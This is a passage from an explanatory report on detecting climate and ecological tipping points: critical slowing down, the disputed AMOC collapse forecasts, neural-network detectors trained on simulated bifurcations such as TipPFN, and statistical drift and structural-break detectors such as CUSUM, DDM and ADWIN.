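where p is the outside forcing. For any fixed p there is a valley floor at x = −p − 1 and a ridge at x = −p + 1. The valley never changes shape, and the recovery rate at its floor is always 2. But when p rises, the whole valley moves sideways and the ball trails behind. The slope can pull the ball along at a speed of at most 1. If p rises faster than that, the ridge overtakes the ball and the system tips, although it would have been perfectly stable at every value of p along the way.

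If the speed of the forcing, r, jumps from 0.5 to 1.1, there is no earlier trend to detect. If r rises gradually towards 1, the trailing ball recovers more and more slowly, at a rate of 2√(1 − r). This is why some cases of rate-induced tipping give a signal and others do not. Lohmann cites simulations in which the Atlantic circulation undergoes rate-induced tipping, and greenhouse gas levels are rising quickly compared with how fast the deep ocean responds.

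Even when the valley does disappear, the warning can come too late. Lohmann simulated a fold with fast forcing 10,000 times. Autocorrelation and variance rose sharply just before the jump, long after the system had passed the threshold. The rise was also much weaker when he estimated it from individual time series, as we have to for the real climate, than when he compared all the runs at each moment.

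Fast forcing can cause false alarms too. A system that crosses a threshold may still return if the forcing reverses soon enough. Two almost identical runs of a chaotic model can also show the same signals even though only one collapses.

### The signal without a threshold

In the formula σ²/(1 − φ²), the variance depends on both the noise and the recovery rate. If the random pushes become twice as strong, the variance quadruples even if the valley has not changed. This could easily happen in a warming climate with more extreme weather. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that slowly strengthening noise can produce an almost perfect upward trend in variance when there is no threshold.

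Masuda's remedy is to test whether the variance rises along the accelerating curve that theory predicts near a threshold or along a straight line. In 100 simulated runs of a system with a fold, the test detected the approaching threshold every time. However, its estimates of the threshold's location varied widely, and those made at the earliest alarms were much too close.

Autocorrelation has a similar weakness. If the weather becomes more persistent, so does any system it disturbs. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, simulated a system that cannot tip, gave it increasingly persistent noise and a drifting average, and applied three methods for predicting a tipping date, all of which should have given none. One method, which fits a complete fold model to the data, always gave a date. A second, which extrapolates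 the autocorrelation, gave one in about three quarters of runs. The third allows for persistent noise and found no overall loss of stability. It still gave a date about half the time, because it extends any slope, however small, and half the slopes point towards a threshold by chance.

Better instruments can also create a false warning signal. Suppose the true autocorrelation is 0.9 throughout, and early measurements have random errors with the same variance as the quantity itself. The errors make up half the variance of the record, so its autocorrelation is 0.45. If new instruments cut the error variance to a tenth of the true variance, the autocorrelation of the record rises to 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, while its total variance falls by 45%. Global Tipping Points recommends looking for this combination, since real slowing down should raise both autocorrelation and variance. It also suggests checking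 the drivers, for example whether rainfall has changed in the same way as the forest that depends on it.

Gaps in old records can have the opposite effect on variance. Researchers often fill them with estimates that stay close to the average, so the early part of the record shows too little variation, and the variance seems to grow as measurements replace the estimates. In all these cases the relation between the indicator and the threshold has changed, and someone who sees only the indicator can mistake that change for an approaching collapse.

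### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back at depth. The salt helps keep the circulation going because salty water is denser and sinks more easily. If meltwater and rain dilute the northern Atlantic, less water sinks, the current brings less salt, and the circulation weakens further. This feedback is the main reason to think the AMOC could tip.

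The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considers a collapse this century very unlikely. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that none of the models behind the IPCC's latest assessment showed an abrupt collapse before 2100, but the IPCC has lowered its confidence in this finding from high to medium.

Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* estimates that just detecting a decline would take 29 to 67 years of such data. For longer records, scientists rely on "fingerprints", usually sea surface temperatures that they expect to vary with the circulation.

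Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy for the circulation's strength. They subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming, because northern waters warm faster. Both the variance and the autocorrelation of the adjusted record had been above their normal range since about 1970.

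They then fitted a fold model in which the AMOC was stable until 1924 and has since moved towards its threshold at a constant pace. Tracking the variance and autocorrelation in 55-year windows gave a tipping date of 2057, and fitting the whole model at once gave 2065. To estimate the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted model and re-estimated the date from each, which gave a 95% range of 2037 to 2109.

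This range assumes that the model is right, so it leaves out the possibility that the AMOC has no fold, that its forcing speeds up or slows down, or that the fingerprint has tracked the AMOC unevenly. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that other mechanisms would increase the uncertainty. When they subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the estimated date moved to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288.

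The range has also changed between versions. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave it as 2034 to 2128 in a preprint of April 2023. The version widely covered in the news that July gave 2025 to 2095, according to Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) disclosed two coding errors in their estimation file in an archive entry called *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*. The journal published a correction in August 2025, and the article now gives 2037 to 2109.

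Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to other data. With the same fingerprint but different temperature datasets, the estimated tipping date ranged from the 2000s to the 3000s. With other fingerprints, the estimates extended beyond the year 4700, and in some cases the method found no date. The datasets differ mainly in how their makers filled the gaps in early records. The variance rises over the whole period only in the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, and at least part of this rise is an artefact of the gap-filling.

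They also questioned the model. It assumes that the effect of a disturbance on the AMOC fades within about four months, whereas in detailed climate models the AMOC varies most over periods of 5 to 100 years. A slow natural swing could therefore look like a trend towards collapse. And the logarithm of carbon dioxide levels, which roughly determines warming, would keep rising at a steady rate only in an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use.

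Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen defended their assumptions by pointing out that the model fits the data closely. To test this argument, Ben-Yami and colleagues generated data from another simple model of the AMOC, which also has a fold but follows different equations. The fit looked about as good as it had for the real data, but the method put the tipping date too early, so a close fit is weak evidence for the estimated date.

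Ben-Yami and colleagues still consider the slowing of the AMOC's recovery rate statistically significant after allowing for uncertainties in the data. But the same uncertainties produce tipping dates from 2050 to infinity. They conclude that the record may show a loss of stability but can't be used to predict when, or whether, the circulation will collapse. The fingerprint may instead reflect a change in the currents south of Greenland, which could tip on their own.

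Lohmann is more sceptical. In several climate models, the strength of the AMOC shows no warning signal before the AMOC collapses, so a fingerprint that follows its strength closely is not necessarily a good indicator. Studies of simulated collapses have found about as many places and variables with falling variance as with rising variance, and anyone who searches enough places and variables will find a signal somewhere.

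Even definite proof of slowing down would not show what state the system is about to tip into. In some models, water stops sinking in one part of the northern Atlantic but continues to sink in another, and simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have found stable states in which only its northern or southern part survives. To learn whether a signal precedes a major collapse or a minor one, scientists need a detailed model of the system. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because the signal was meant to give a warning without such a model.

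Some researchers use indicators based on the physics of one particular collapse. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, made the AMOC collapse in a complex climate model by adding fresh water. The amount of fresh water that the AMOC carried across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum before the collapse. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggested to them that the real AMOC is also heading toward collapse. The usual statistical signals, by contrast, depended on which years before the simulated collapse the researchers analysed.

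*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used reconstructions along the same latitude to estimate a tipping date of 2050, with a 10–90% range of 2037 to 2064. This is close to the Ditlevsens' result, but it comes from a short record and, according to the paper, the agreement may be a coincidence. *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024) analysed the freshwater indicator with different statistical methods and found no reliable sign of an imminent collapse, but did not rule one out.

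The dispute continued into 2026. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the view that a threshold is approaching. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) responded to the corrected range of 2037 to 2109 in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, again rejecting such dates.

Researchers also disagree on whether the AMOC has weakened. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds no sign of it. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) see indirect evidence of weakening in the Gulf Stream's northward drift near Cape Hatteras, which satellites have recorded since 1993. In their ocean simulation, the current jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC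 collapsed. Such a jump would be a much clearer signal than a slow rise in variance, but the evidence for it comes from a single simulated collapse, and the real ocean may not follow the same sequence.

### Learning only from collapses

Researchers have often tested warning signals on systems they knew had collapsed, such as polluted lakes or the climate at the end of an ice age. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed why this makes the signals look more reliable than they are. They simulated systems that tip purely by chance and picked out the runs that did. Common warning signals appeared before these collapses more often than they should have, even though the systems were not approaching a threshold.

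A ball that crosses the ridge by chance must first have climbed the slope, and the run of pushes in one direction that carried it up looks like slow recovery and high variance. The ball also spends many quieter stretches in the same valley, but a researcher who starts from known collapses never looks at them.

The fallacy in the title is treating the share of events that a signal preceded as the probability of an event after a signal. The BIS warns about the same mistake with banking crises. Suppose a signal appears before 80% of collapses and in 30% of similar periods without a collapse. A study of collapses alone will report the 80%, but if only 5% of monitored systems collapse within the forecast period, just 12% of warnings will be followed by a collapse.

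This calculation needs a base rate, but no one can count past cases for a system like the AMOC, so estimates have to come from climate models, traces of the distant past, or expert judgement. Global Tipping Points therefore recommends treating slowing down as a warning only when there is independent evidence that the system can tip. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022) chose climate models with unusually many abrupt shifts to test a neural network, and they acknowledge that the network would need further tuning to reduce false alarms on real data.

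### Turning a trend into a forecast that can fail

The October 2026 paper by Du Plessis and colleagues asks how anyone could measure the skill of such warnings. It is a review and reports no new scores. Its first requirement is a time limit, since no observation could ever refute a forecast that the AMOC will tip "at some point". For a fold, the forecaster takes the present value of λ² and its yearly trend, and calculates the value at the end of the chosen period:

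C = present value of λ² + trend × length of period

The forecast gives a warning if C is below a threshold κ. In the earlier example, λ² was 0.64 and was falling by 0.0072 a year, so C is 0.28 for a 50-year forecast and −0.08 for a 100-year forecast. Only the longer forecast gives a warning if κ is 0, but both do if κ is 0.3. A higher κ catches more collapses but also raises more false alarms.

Du Plessis and colleagues recommend scoring the warnings by informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. A perfect indicator scores 1 and guesswork scores 0. The signal in the example above would score 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Because the score does not depend on how common collapses are, it is useful for comparing methods, but a government cannot use it to work out how likely a warning is to be right.

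The best choice of κ also depends on what people can do with a warning and what they lose if they are wrong. They don't need to wait for a warning to take a measure that costs nothing and can only help. A warning ten years ahead comes too late for a measure that takes five years to agree on and ten to carry out.

Du Plessis and colleagues list four conditions for the usual method to work. The system must approach a bifurcation slowly, the noise must be weak and simple, the data must be good and frequent enough, and the forcing must keep its trend while the system is close enough to the threshold for the simple equations to hold. Even if the system is heading for a bifurcation, extrapolation can fail because the forcing reverses, a different part of the system becomes the slowest to recover, or a small tipping event comes before the large one.

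They see no accepted way to calculate the probability that these conditions hold, so every forecast of this kind depends on them. Researchers also can't use real climate tipping events to establish how reliable the forecasts are, because the outcome is known only after the event has happened. They have to rely largely on simulations in which some runs tip and others do not.

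## Can a detector trained on simulated collapses recognise other ones?

Simulations can also supply training examples. A neural network needs many thousands of time series to learn what comes before a collapse, and no field has records of that many real collapses. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) trained a network on simulated collapses of invented systems and then applied it to real systems. Several later detectors reuse their method or their training data.

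### Learning from random equations

The method relies on the mathematical result that, close to a bifurcation, even a system with many variables behaves like one of a few simple equations, called normal forms. Bury and colleagues used folds, Hopf bifurcations and transcritical bifurcations. In a transcritical bifurcation, two states swap stability, usually without a jump. The onset of an epidemic is an example. Below a certain rate of transmission the disease dies out, and just above that rate a small number of people have it at any time.

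Critical slowing down precedes all three types, so a rise in variance does not reveal which one is coming. A network might be able to tell. If x is the distance from the valley floor, then

dx/dt = −λx + ax² + bx³ + …

Variance and autocorrelation mainly reflect the first term. Near the threshold, λ is almost zero and the ball wanders further from the floor, so the other terms, which differ between the types, begin to affect the series. Bury and colleagues did not test whether their network uses these terms.

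To build the training set, the researchers wrote pairs of equations for two variables, with every term up to the third power, and drew the 20 coefficients at random. They then set half of the coefficients to zero and made those of the cubic terms negative, which helps stop the values from growing without limit. If the system settled into a steady state, a program varied each nonzero coefficient and looked for bifurcations. For each bifurcation, they ran two simulations with random noise: a forced run, in which the coefficient moved steadily to the threshold, and a null run, in which it stayed fixed. They cut each series off before any jump, so that the network learned only from the data leading up to it, and subtracted a smooth trend from every series.

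This gave 500,000 series of 500 points and 200,000 series of 1,500 points, split equally among the three bifurcations and the nulls. The network gives a probability for each of these four classes. On held-out series, its F1 score, which combines the share of calls that are right with the share of cases caught, was 84.2% for short series and 88.2% for long ones.

The harder test used six systems from outside the training set. Three were simulations: a harvested population, a predator and its prey, and a disease whose spread depends on opinions about vaccination. The other three were real: sediments that record losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean, a heated tube that starts to hum, and seven abrupt climate changes in the distant past. The network discriminated much better than variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons. On the climate changes, it did about as well as autocorrelation.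 For the disease, all three methods performed close to chance when they used the number of infectious people, but the network did well when it used the share of people who favoured vaccination.

Bury and colleagues chose real records that earlier studies had linked to critical slowing down. Tests on these records are good evidence that the network detects this signal better than older indicators do, but they do not measure how often a collapse happens without it.

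Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues developed a similar network in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (2022), and Dylewsky and colleagues adapted the approach to phase transitions in climate models. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023) presents a classifier for five types of bifurcation in systems that change in steps, which earlier training sets had left out.

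### Unfamiliar transitions, noise and processing

A classifier has to assign every series to one of the types it was trained on. Grohganz, Bury and colleagues (2026), in *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, wanted to detect abrupt changes in the geological record, so they trained a network on only the fold and null series from the 2021 set. When they tested it on 100 series approaching a transcritical bifurcation, it classified 76% of them as folds. The fold label correctly indicated that these systems were losing stability, but a transcritical change is usually gradual and easy to reverse, so people who expected a fold would prepare for the wrong event.

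Grohganz and colleagues added a check to catch such mistakes. It calculates an "energy score" from the network's raw outputs, and the score is high when a series strongly resembles something in the training set. Their cut-off correctly rejected about two thirds of the transcritical series, but it also rejected about a third of the genuine folds. Noisier series of either type got higher scores, so the check partly measures noise.

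On real records, the detector's result could depend on the length of the series. For a sudden warming about 56 million years ago, the version for long series gave a 99% probability of a fold in the carbon record. The version for short series, applied to the last 500 points of the same record, gave an 87% probability of no bifurcation. The energy check then rejected the fold. No independent record shows which answer is right.

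The kind of noise may matter too. Bury and colleagues trained only on white noise, in which each random disturbance is independent of the last, whereas real weather persists. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2024) tested a related network on three ecological models with white noise and three climate models with persistent noise. The network estimated where the threshold lay from the time series and the outside forcing, with an average error of about 9%. This is encouraging, but all the test systems were heading for a threshold, and persistent noise is most misleading in systems that are not heading for one.

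Even a change in data processing can make a detector behave unexpectedly. In *Deep learning for tipping points*, Dablander and Bury (2022) gave the 2021 network a simulated series that had a constant autocorrelation of 0.5 and was not approaching any threshold, and found that the network behaved in unintended ways. They attribute this to preprocessing in the paper's title, and later users such as Grohganz and colleagues remove trends with the same filter as in training.

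Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*. They trained a network on one simple system with rate-induced tipping and tested it on series from the same kind of system. Its AUROC was 0.273 when they stretched 64 points to the length the network needs, and 0.959 when they padded 128 points to that length.

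### How null series set the false alarm rate

The false alarm rate depends on the choice of null series as much as on the detector. During training, the network learns how common each kind of series is among the tipping systems and among the nulls. If every null has constant noise, growing variance is rare among them, so the network gives a series with growing variance a probability of tipping close to 1, even if the variance grew only because the noise did.

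The network also takes its base rate from the training set. Three quarters of the series in the 2021 set end in a transition, so an output of 75% for "some transition" provides no evidence either way. Suppose the network gives 90%, but only 5% of the monitored systems will tip. An output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which are three times the training odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying the real odds of 1 to 19 by three gives 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. This calculation assumes that the network is well calibrated and that the monitored systems produce the same kinds of series as the training systems.

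The choice of nulls also matters in testing. Bury and colleagues had no real nulls for their sediment and climate records, so they fitted a simple autocorrelation model to the first fifth of each record and generated artificial series from it. These series have constant noise and autocorrelation by construction, so they contain none of the instrument changes, filled gaps or stormier decades that can look like slowing down in real records. The heated tube was a fairer test, because its nulls were recordings of the real tube at a constant voltage.

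In an invented example, a detector catches 80% of collapses and raises false alarms for 5% of nulls with constant noise, but for 40% of nulls with growing noise. If half of the real systems that do not tip have growing noise, the false alarm rate rises to 22.5%. If 5% of all systems tip, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 46% to 16%. Informedness, the score that Du Plessis and colleagues recommend, falls from 0.75 to about 0.58.

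Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, used deliberately difficult nulls to test a detector of flickering, in which noise pushes a system back and forth between two stable states, often shortly before one of them disappears. They trained a network on 2,000 flickering series and 2,000 nulls from simple one-variable equations, then tested it on six different equations. In the test nulls, conditions stayed fixed but the noise grew and then shrank during the middle third of the series. Variance rose in both groups, so variance as an indicator had an AUROC of about 0.5 for most of the equations. The network did much better on all six, even though its training nulls had constant noise, so it had evidently learned to detect more than rising variance.

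However, none of these nulls switched between states. With strong enough noise, a system can flicker indefinitely under fixed conditions, and the test does not show whether the network would raise an alarm for it. The real data can't show this either, because all five records end in a transition. The network detected flickering in the body temperatures of two dormice before hibernation and in sediments from the end of a humid period in Africa. It gave no signal for two other dormouse records. The paper calls these missed detections in one place and suggests in another that the model was avoiding false positives, but they were misses if the signal is meant to warn of hibernation.

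### TipPFN

Sevinchan and colleagues designed their detector, TipPFN, to use examples at the moment of prediction, without retraining. The user gives it the series to be assessed and, if available, a few others from the same system whose distance to the threshold is known or can be estimated. TipPFN is a prior-data fitted network, a type of network that learns from a huge number of small artificial prediction tasks how to make predictions from whatever data it receives.

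The training systems again came from random equations with fold, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations. This time the equations also drove 14 other variables, connected to one another at random, and the network might receive any selection of them. About 120,000 such systems produced roughly a million tasks. In each task the network had to estimate the relative distance to the threshold,

Λ = 1 − (share of the way that the forcing has moved from its starting value to the threshold)

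which is 1 at the start and 0 at the threshold. In effect, TipPFN works out which kinds of training system could have produced the data, and averages their predictions:

P(Λ | data) = sum over systems of P(Λ | data, system) × P(system | data)

Examples from the same system make the second factor more precise, but the sum does not include any kind of system that the training process could never generate.

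The null cases in the tests were harder than in most earlier work. In the simulated bifurcation tests, they included systems that moved away from the threshold and systems that approached it but stopped short. The paper's main result is that TipPFN beat all the other methods on average across 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology. The detailed results cover 15 systems, three of which are new series of the types used in training. The AUROC scores, averaged by group, are as follows:

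| Test systems | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, one example | TipPFN, two examples | Trend in variance | Bury and colleagues' network | Network for rate-induced tipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training types (3) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Other simulated bifurcations (5) | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Simulated rate-induced tipping (4) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
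| Real records (3) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| All (15) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

On unfamiliar systems with a bifurcation, TipPFN without examples scored hardly better than the 2021 network. The comparison favours TipPFN, because the older network needs at least 500 points and was given 128 stretched to that length. Most of the improvement came from the examples. TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables of data, could not use them as well and averaged only 0.67 with the same two examples.

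Sevinchan and colleagues also tested Zhuge and colleagues' network, which averaged 0.44 on the simulated systems even though it had the forcing as an extra input. It was built to estimate where a threshold lies, and that ability did not transfer to predicting which systems would reach one.

Without examples, TipPFN was no better than chance on rate-induced tipping, which was missing from its training. In a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, its AUROC was 0.257, so it usually ranked the safe runs as more dangerous than the ones that tipped. The design of the test probably explains this. The flow of fresh water into the ocean increases quickly in the tipping runs and slowly in the safe ones, and both reach the same final rate at the same moment. A hundred time units before that moment, the safe runs have gone through 89% of the increase and the tipping runs only 35%. The safe runs are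 therefore closer to the ordinary threshold, so a detector that measures closeness to that threshold ranks them as more dangerous.

The 2021 network scored 0.102 on the same runs. Reversing its ranking would give 0.898, but nobody would know to reverse it without having seen runs with known outcomes. The examples give TipPFN this information, and its score rose to 0.782 with one example and 0.913 with two. But in a model of soil that heats up as its carbon decays, its score fell from 0.767 without examples to 0.665 with two.

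A specialised detector can still do better than TipPFN. With the best settings for each system, the network for rate-induced tipping scored 0.982 on the Atlantic model, compared with 0.924 for TipPFN. Sevinchan and colleagues chose these settings using the test results, which they estimate typically adds 0.01 to 0.03 to a score.

There is much less evidence on noise-induced tipping, because none of the simulated tests isolates it. The paper puts two real cases in this category. One is an experiment in which water fleas died out as their food supply shrank, where TipPFN scored 0.53 without examples and 0.83 with two. But the paper also describes these extinctions as crossing a transcritical bifurcation, so they don't test noise-induced tipping alone. The other is a 1996 power blackout in the western United States. TipPFN warned of it two minutes before the failure became apparent, but this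 was a single series, with no quiet days for comparison.

Results on the other real records were uneven. For epileptic seizures, the score was 0.674 without examples, 0.361 with one and 0.816 with two. The null cases were periods at least an hour from any seizure, so the test left out the time around seizures, when false alarms may be more common. On recordings from a combustion chamber, no method in the main comparison scored above 0.57, though TipPFN improved when given four examples that had all tipped.

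### Has the boundary moved or gone?

Networks trained on a wider range of simulations often work on systems that were not in their training data, provided that those systems lose stability in a familiar way. An indicator fitted to one lake, by contrast, may fail on the next. This is a considerable advance, but each new kind of transition has so far needed either new training data, as with flickering and systems that change in steps, or examples from the system itself.

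A training set could plausibly include every typical kind of bifurcation, because there are mathematically only a few typical ways for a system at equilibrium to lose stability when one condition changes. But no theorem limits the ways a stable system can look unstable. New instruments, stronger storms, more persistent weather and combinations of these are all possible nulls, meaning cases where the data change but no transition is coming. Researchers can add the nulls they think of, and the false alarm rate they measure will hold for those but may not hold for others.

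Another approach is to train on data that resembles the system of interest. In *Learning from the past*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on surrogates of historical data, which are artificial series that imitate a system's past records. TipPFN's examples serve much the same purpose. Both approaches require records of earlier transitions in the same system or a similar one.

A detector for the Atlantic circulation would have to be trained on examples from climate models. For the water fleas, simulated examples worked at least as well as real ones, but there the researchers could check the results against 30 observed extinctions.

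## How can a change of regime be detected while it is happening?

Researchers can train a detector on simulated collapses, but they cannot simulate every way an indicator might fail. They can also monitor an indicator while it is in use and look for signs that the regime has changed.

How well monitors can detect a change of regime while it is happening depends mainly on how soon the outcomes become known. Forecasters can check flu estimates within weeks, but recession forecasts only after a year or more. Without outcomes, monitors can detect some changes but not others, however much data they have.

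### CUSUM

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a method for noticing when a factory's output had moved off target. The method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), works equally well on forecast errors. For each new error x, measured in units of its usual standard deviation, the forecaster updates a running total:

C = max(0, C + x − 0.5)

An alarm sounds when C rises above a threshold, here 3. Subtracting 0.5 each time makes C tend to fall as long as the errors average zero. C cannot go below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm.

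In this example, the forecasts become too low after the second period, so the errors shift upwards.

| Period | Error x | x − 0.5 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

The alarm sounds at the seventh error, the fifth after the shift. None of these errors is unusual by itself. About one error in 18 would exceed even the largest, 1.6, by chance. CUSUM responds to a run of errors in the same direction, such as Google's overestimates of flu in 100 of 108 weeks.

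With a threshold of 2, the alarm would have sounded two periods earlier. With a threshold of 4, it would still be silent. A lower threshold also gives more false alarms. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives these average waiting times:

| Threshold | Periods until a false alarm, if nothing shifts | Periods until the alarm, after a shift of 1 | Periods until the alarm, after a shift of 0.5 |
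|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 | 27 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | 38 |

Raising the threshold by 1 roughly triples the time between false alarms and delays the detection of a shift of 1 by only two periods. This trade-off is worthwhile for weekly data, but for a quarterly indicator even a delay of 6.4 periods is more than a year and a half.

This version detects only upward shifts in the errors, so forecasters usually run a second sum on −x. Neither sum is designed to detect a change in the spread of the errors, and both are slow to detect a shift of less than 0.5 in their average. The waiting times also assume independent errors. If each error resembles the last, as with overlapping recession forecasts, false alarms come much sooner.

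### Detectors that watch the error rate

Many indicators give a yes-or-no answer. Researchers who study long streams of such answers call a change of regime "drift" and have built many detectors for it.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) of 2004, one of the best known, tracks the share p of wrong answers among the n cases since its last reset, along with the standard error of that share, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). While nothing changes, p settles and s shrinks. DDM stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest as p₀ and s₀. It gives a warning when p + s rises above p₀ + 2s₀ and signals drift above p₀ + 3s₀. According to *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026), the system starts storing cases for a possible update at the warning level and replaces the model at the drift level.

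DDM becomes slower to detect drift the longer a model performs well, because p is an average over the whole period since the reset. Suppose a model's error rate suddenly rises from 10% to 30%. DDM needs about 100 more cases to declare drift if the rise comes after 1,000 cases, and about 300 if it comes after 10,000.

ADWIN (2007), short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ too much, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows in quiet times and shrinks after a change. In the basic version, parts with n₁ and n₂ cases must differ by more than

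√(½ × ln(4n/δ) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where n = n₁ + n₂, and a smaller δ means fewer false alarms. With δ = 0.002, the error rates of two halves of 500 cases each must differ by 17 percentage points, and those of two halves of 5,000 by about 6.

Neither method can detect a change that leaves the overall error rate the same, and for rare events even a serious failure hardly affects that rate. Suppose 1% of visitors to the clinic have the infection. The thermometer's alarm goes off for 90% of infected visitors and 5% of everyone else, so it is wrong for 5.05% of visitors. If a new strain reduces the 90% to 30%, the alarm misses most infections, but its error rate rises only to 5.65%. If this happens after 10,000 visitors, DDM will reach its warning level but, chance fluctuations aside, will never declare drift. The clinic could track the error rate among infected visitors separately, but only one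 visitor in a hundred would add to that record.

### Tests for structural breaks

Economists often want to know whether a whole equation has changed, for example the level and slope of a trend. Gregory Chow's test (1960) is for a suspected break at a known date. The analyst fits the equation once to all the data and then separately to the data before and after the date. If S, S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors from these three fits, n is the number of readings and k is the number of coefficients, then

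F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

Two separate fits are always at least as close to the data as a single one. A high F means the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. Suppose the readings are 1, 3, 2 and 2 before the date and 5, 4, 6 and 5 after it, and the equation is a constant. The squared errors add up to 4 around the two separate averages and to 22 around the common average. F is then 18/(4/6) = 27, far above the 5% critical value of 6.0.

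The usual critical value for an F test is too low if the analyst picked the break date by looking at the data, because the highest of many F values will often be large by chance. Tests for an unknown date therefore try every candidate date and compare the highest F with a stricter critical value. For one coefficient and a large sample, the critical value rises from 3.8 to almost 9. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, 1998) extends the approach to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, the method finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error, then tests whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance would explain.

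Break tests cannot detect pure covariate shift, because it leaves the true coefficients unchanged. They also date old breaks better than they detect new ones, because they need enough readings on both sides of a break. Analysts commonly exclude the first and last 15% of a series from the candidate break dates, which in a 20-year record rules out the latest three years. This is a problem for anyone asking whether AI progress has recently sped up, as the next section discusses.

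### Recent tests of drift detectors

Even when outcomes are available immediately, drift detectors make many mistakes. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing changes and then introduced one at a random point. For a sudden concept shift, in which all cases of one class received the label of another, the best of 14 detectors, SEED, had an F1 score of only 0.37, while ADWIN scored 0.16 and DDM 0.09. Another detector, GMA, caught at least 97% of each kind of change, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. Gradual changes were harder for most detectors than sudden ones.

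A detector's performance also depends on the model it monitors. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested the same detectors with different classifiers on a stream of gradually changing data. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier, the detector DDM went 238,456 cases between false alarms but missed 70% of the changes. With a decision tree that kept learning, it went 1,408 cases between false alarms and missed 40%.

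Faster detection again came with more frequent false alarms. With naive Bayes, ADWIN needed 518 cases on average to detect a change and CUSUM needed 2,858, but CUSUM went nine times as long between false alarms. The average delays exclude missed changes, which were 40% for ADWIN and 60% for CUSUM.

### Detecting a shift without outcomes

When outcomes are missing, a monitor can still compare new inputs with old ones. A two-sample test calculates how likely two sets of readings would be to differ at least this much if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single variable. It plots the share of readings at or below each value for each set, then measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

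An image consists of hundreds or thousands of measurements, which makes a direct comparison difficult. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of summarising images before testing them. The best summary was the output of an ordinary image classifier, which a developer would usually have already. The steps are as follows:

1. Run the classifier on old, held-out images and record the probability it gives to each of the ten classes.
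2. Do the same with the new images.
3. Compare the old and new probabilities for each class with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
4. Raise an alarm if any of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10, or 0.005. Dividing by ten keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

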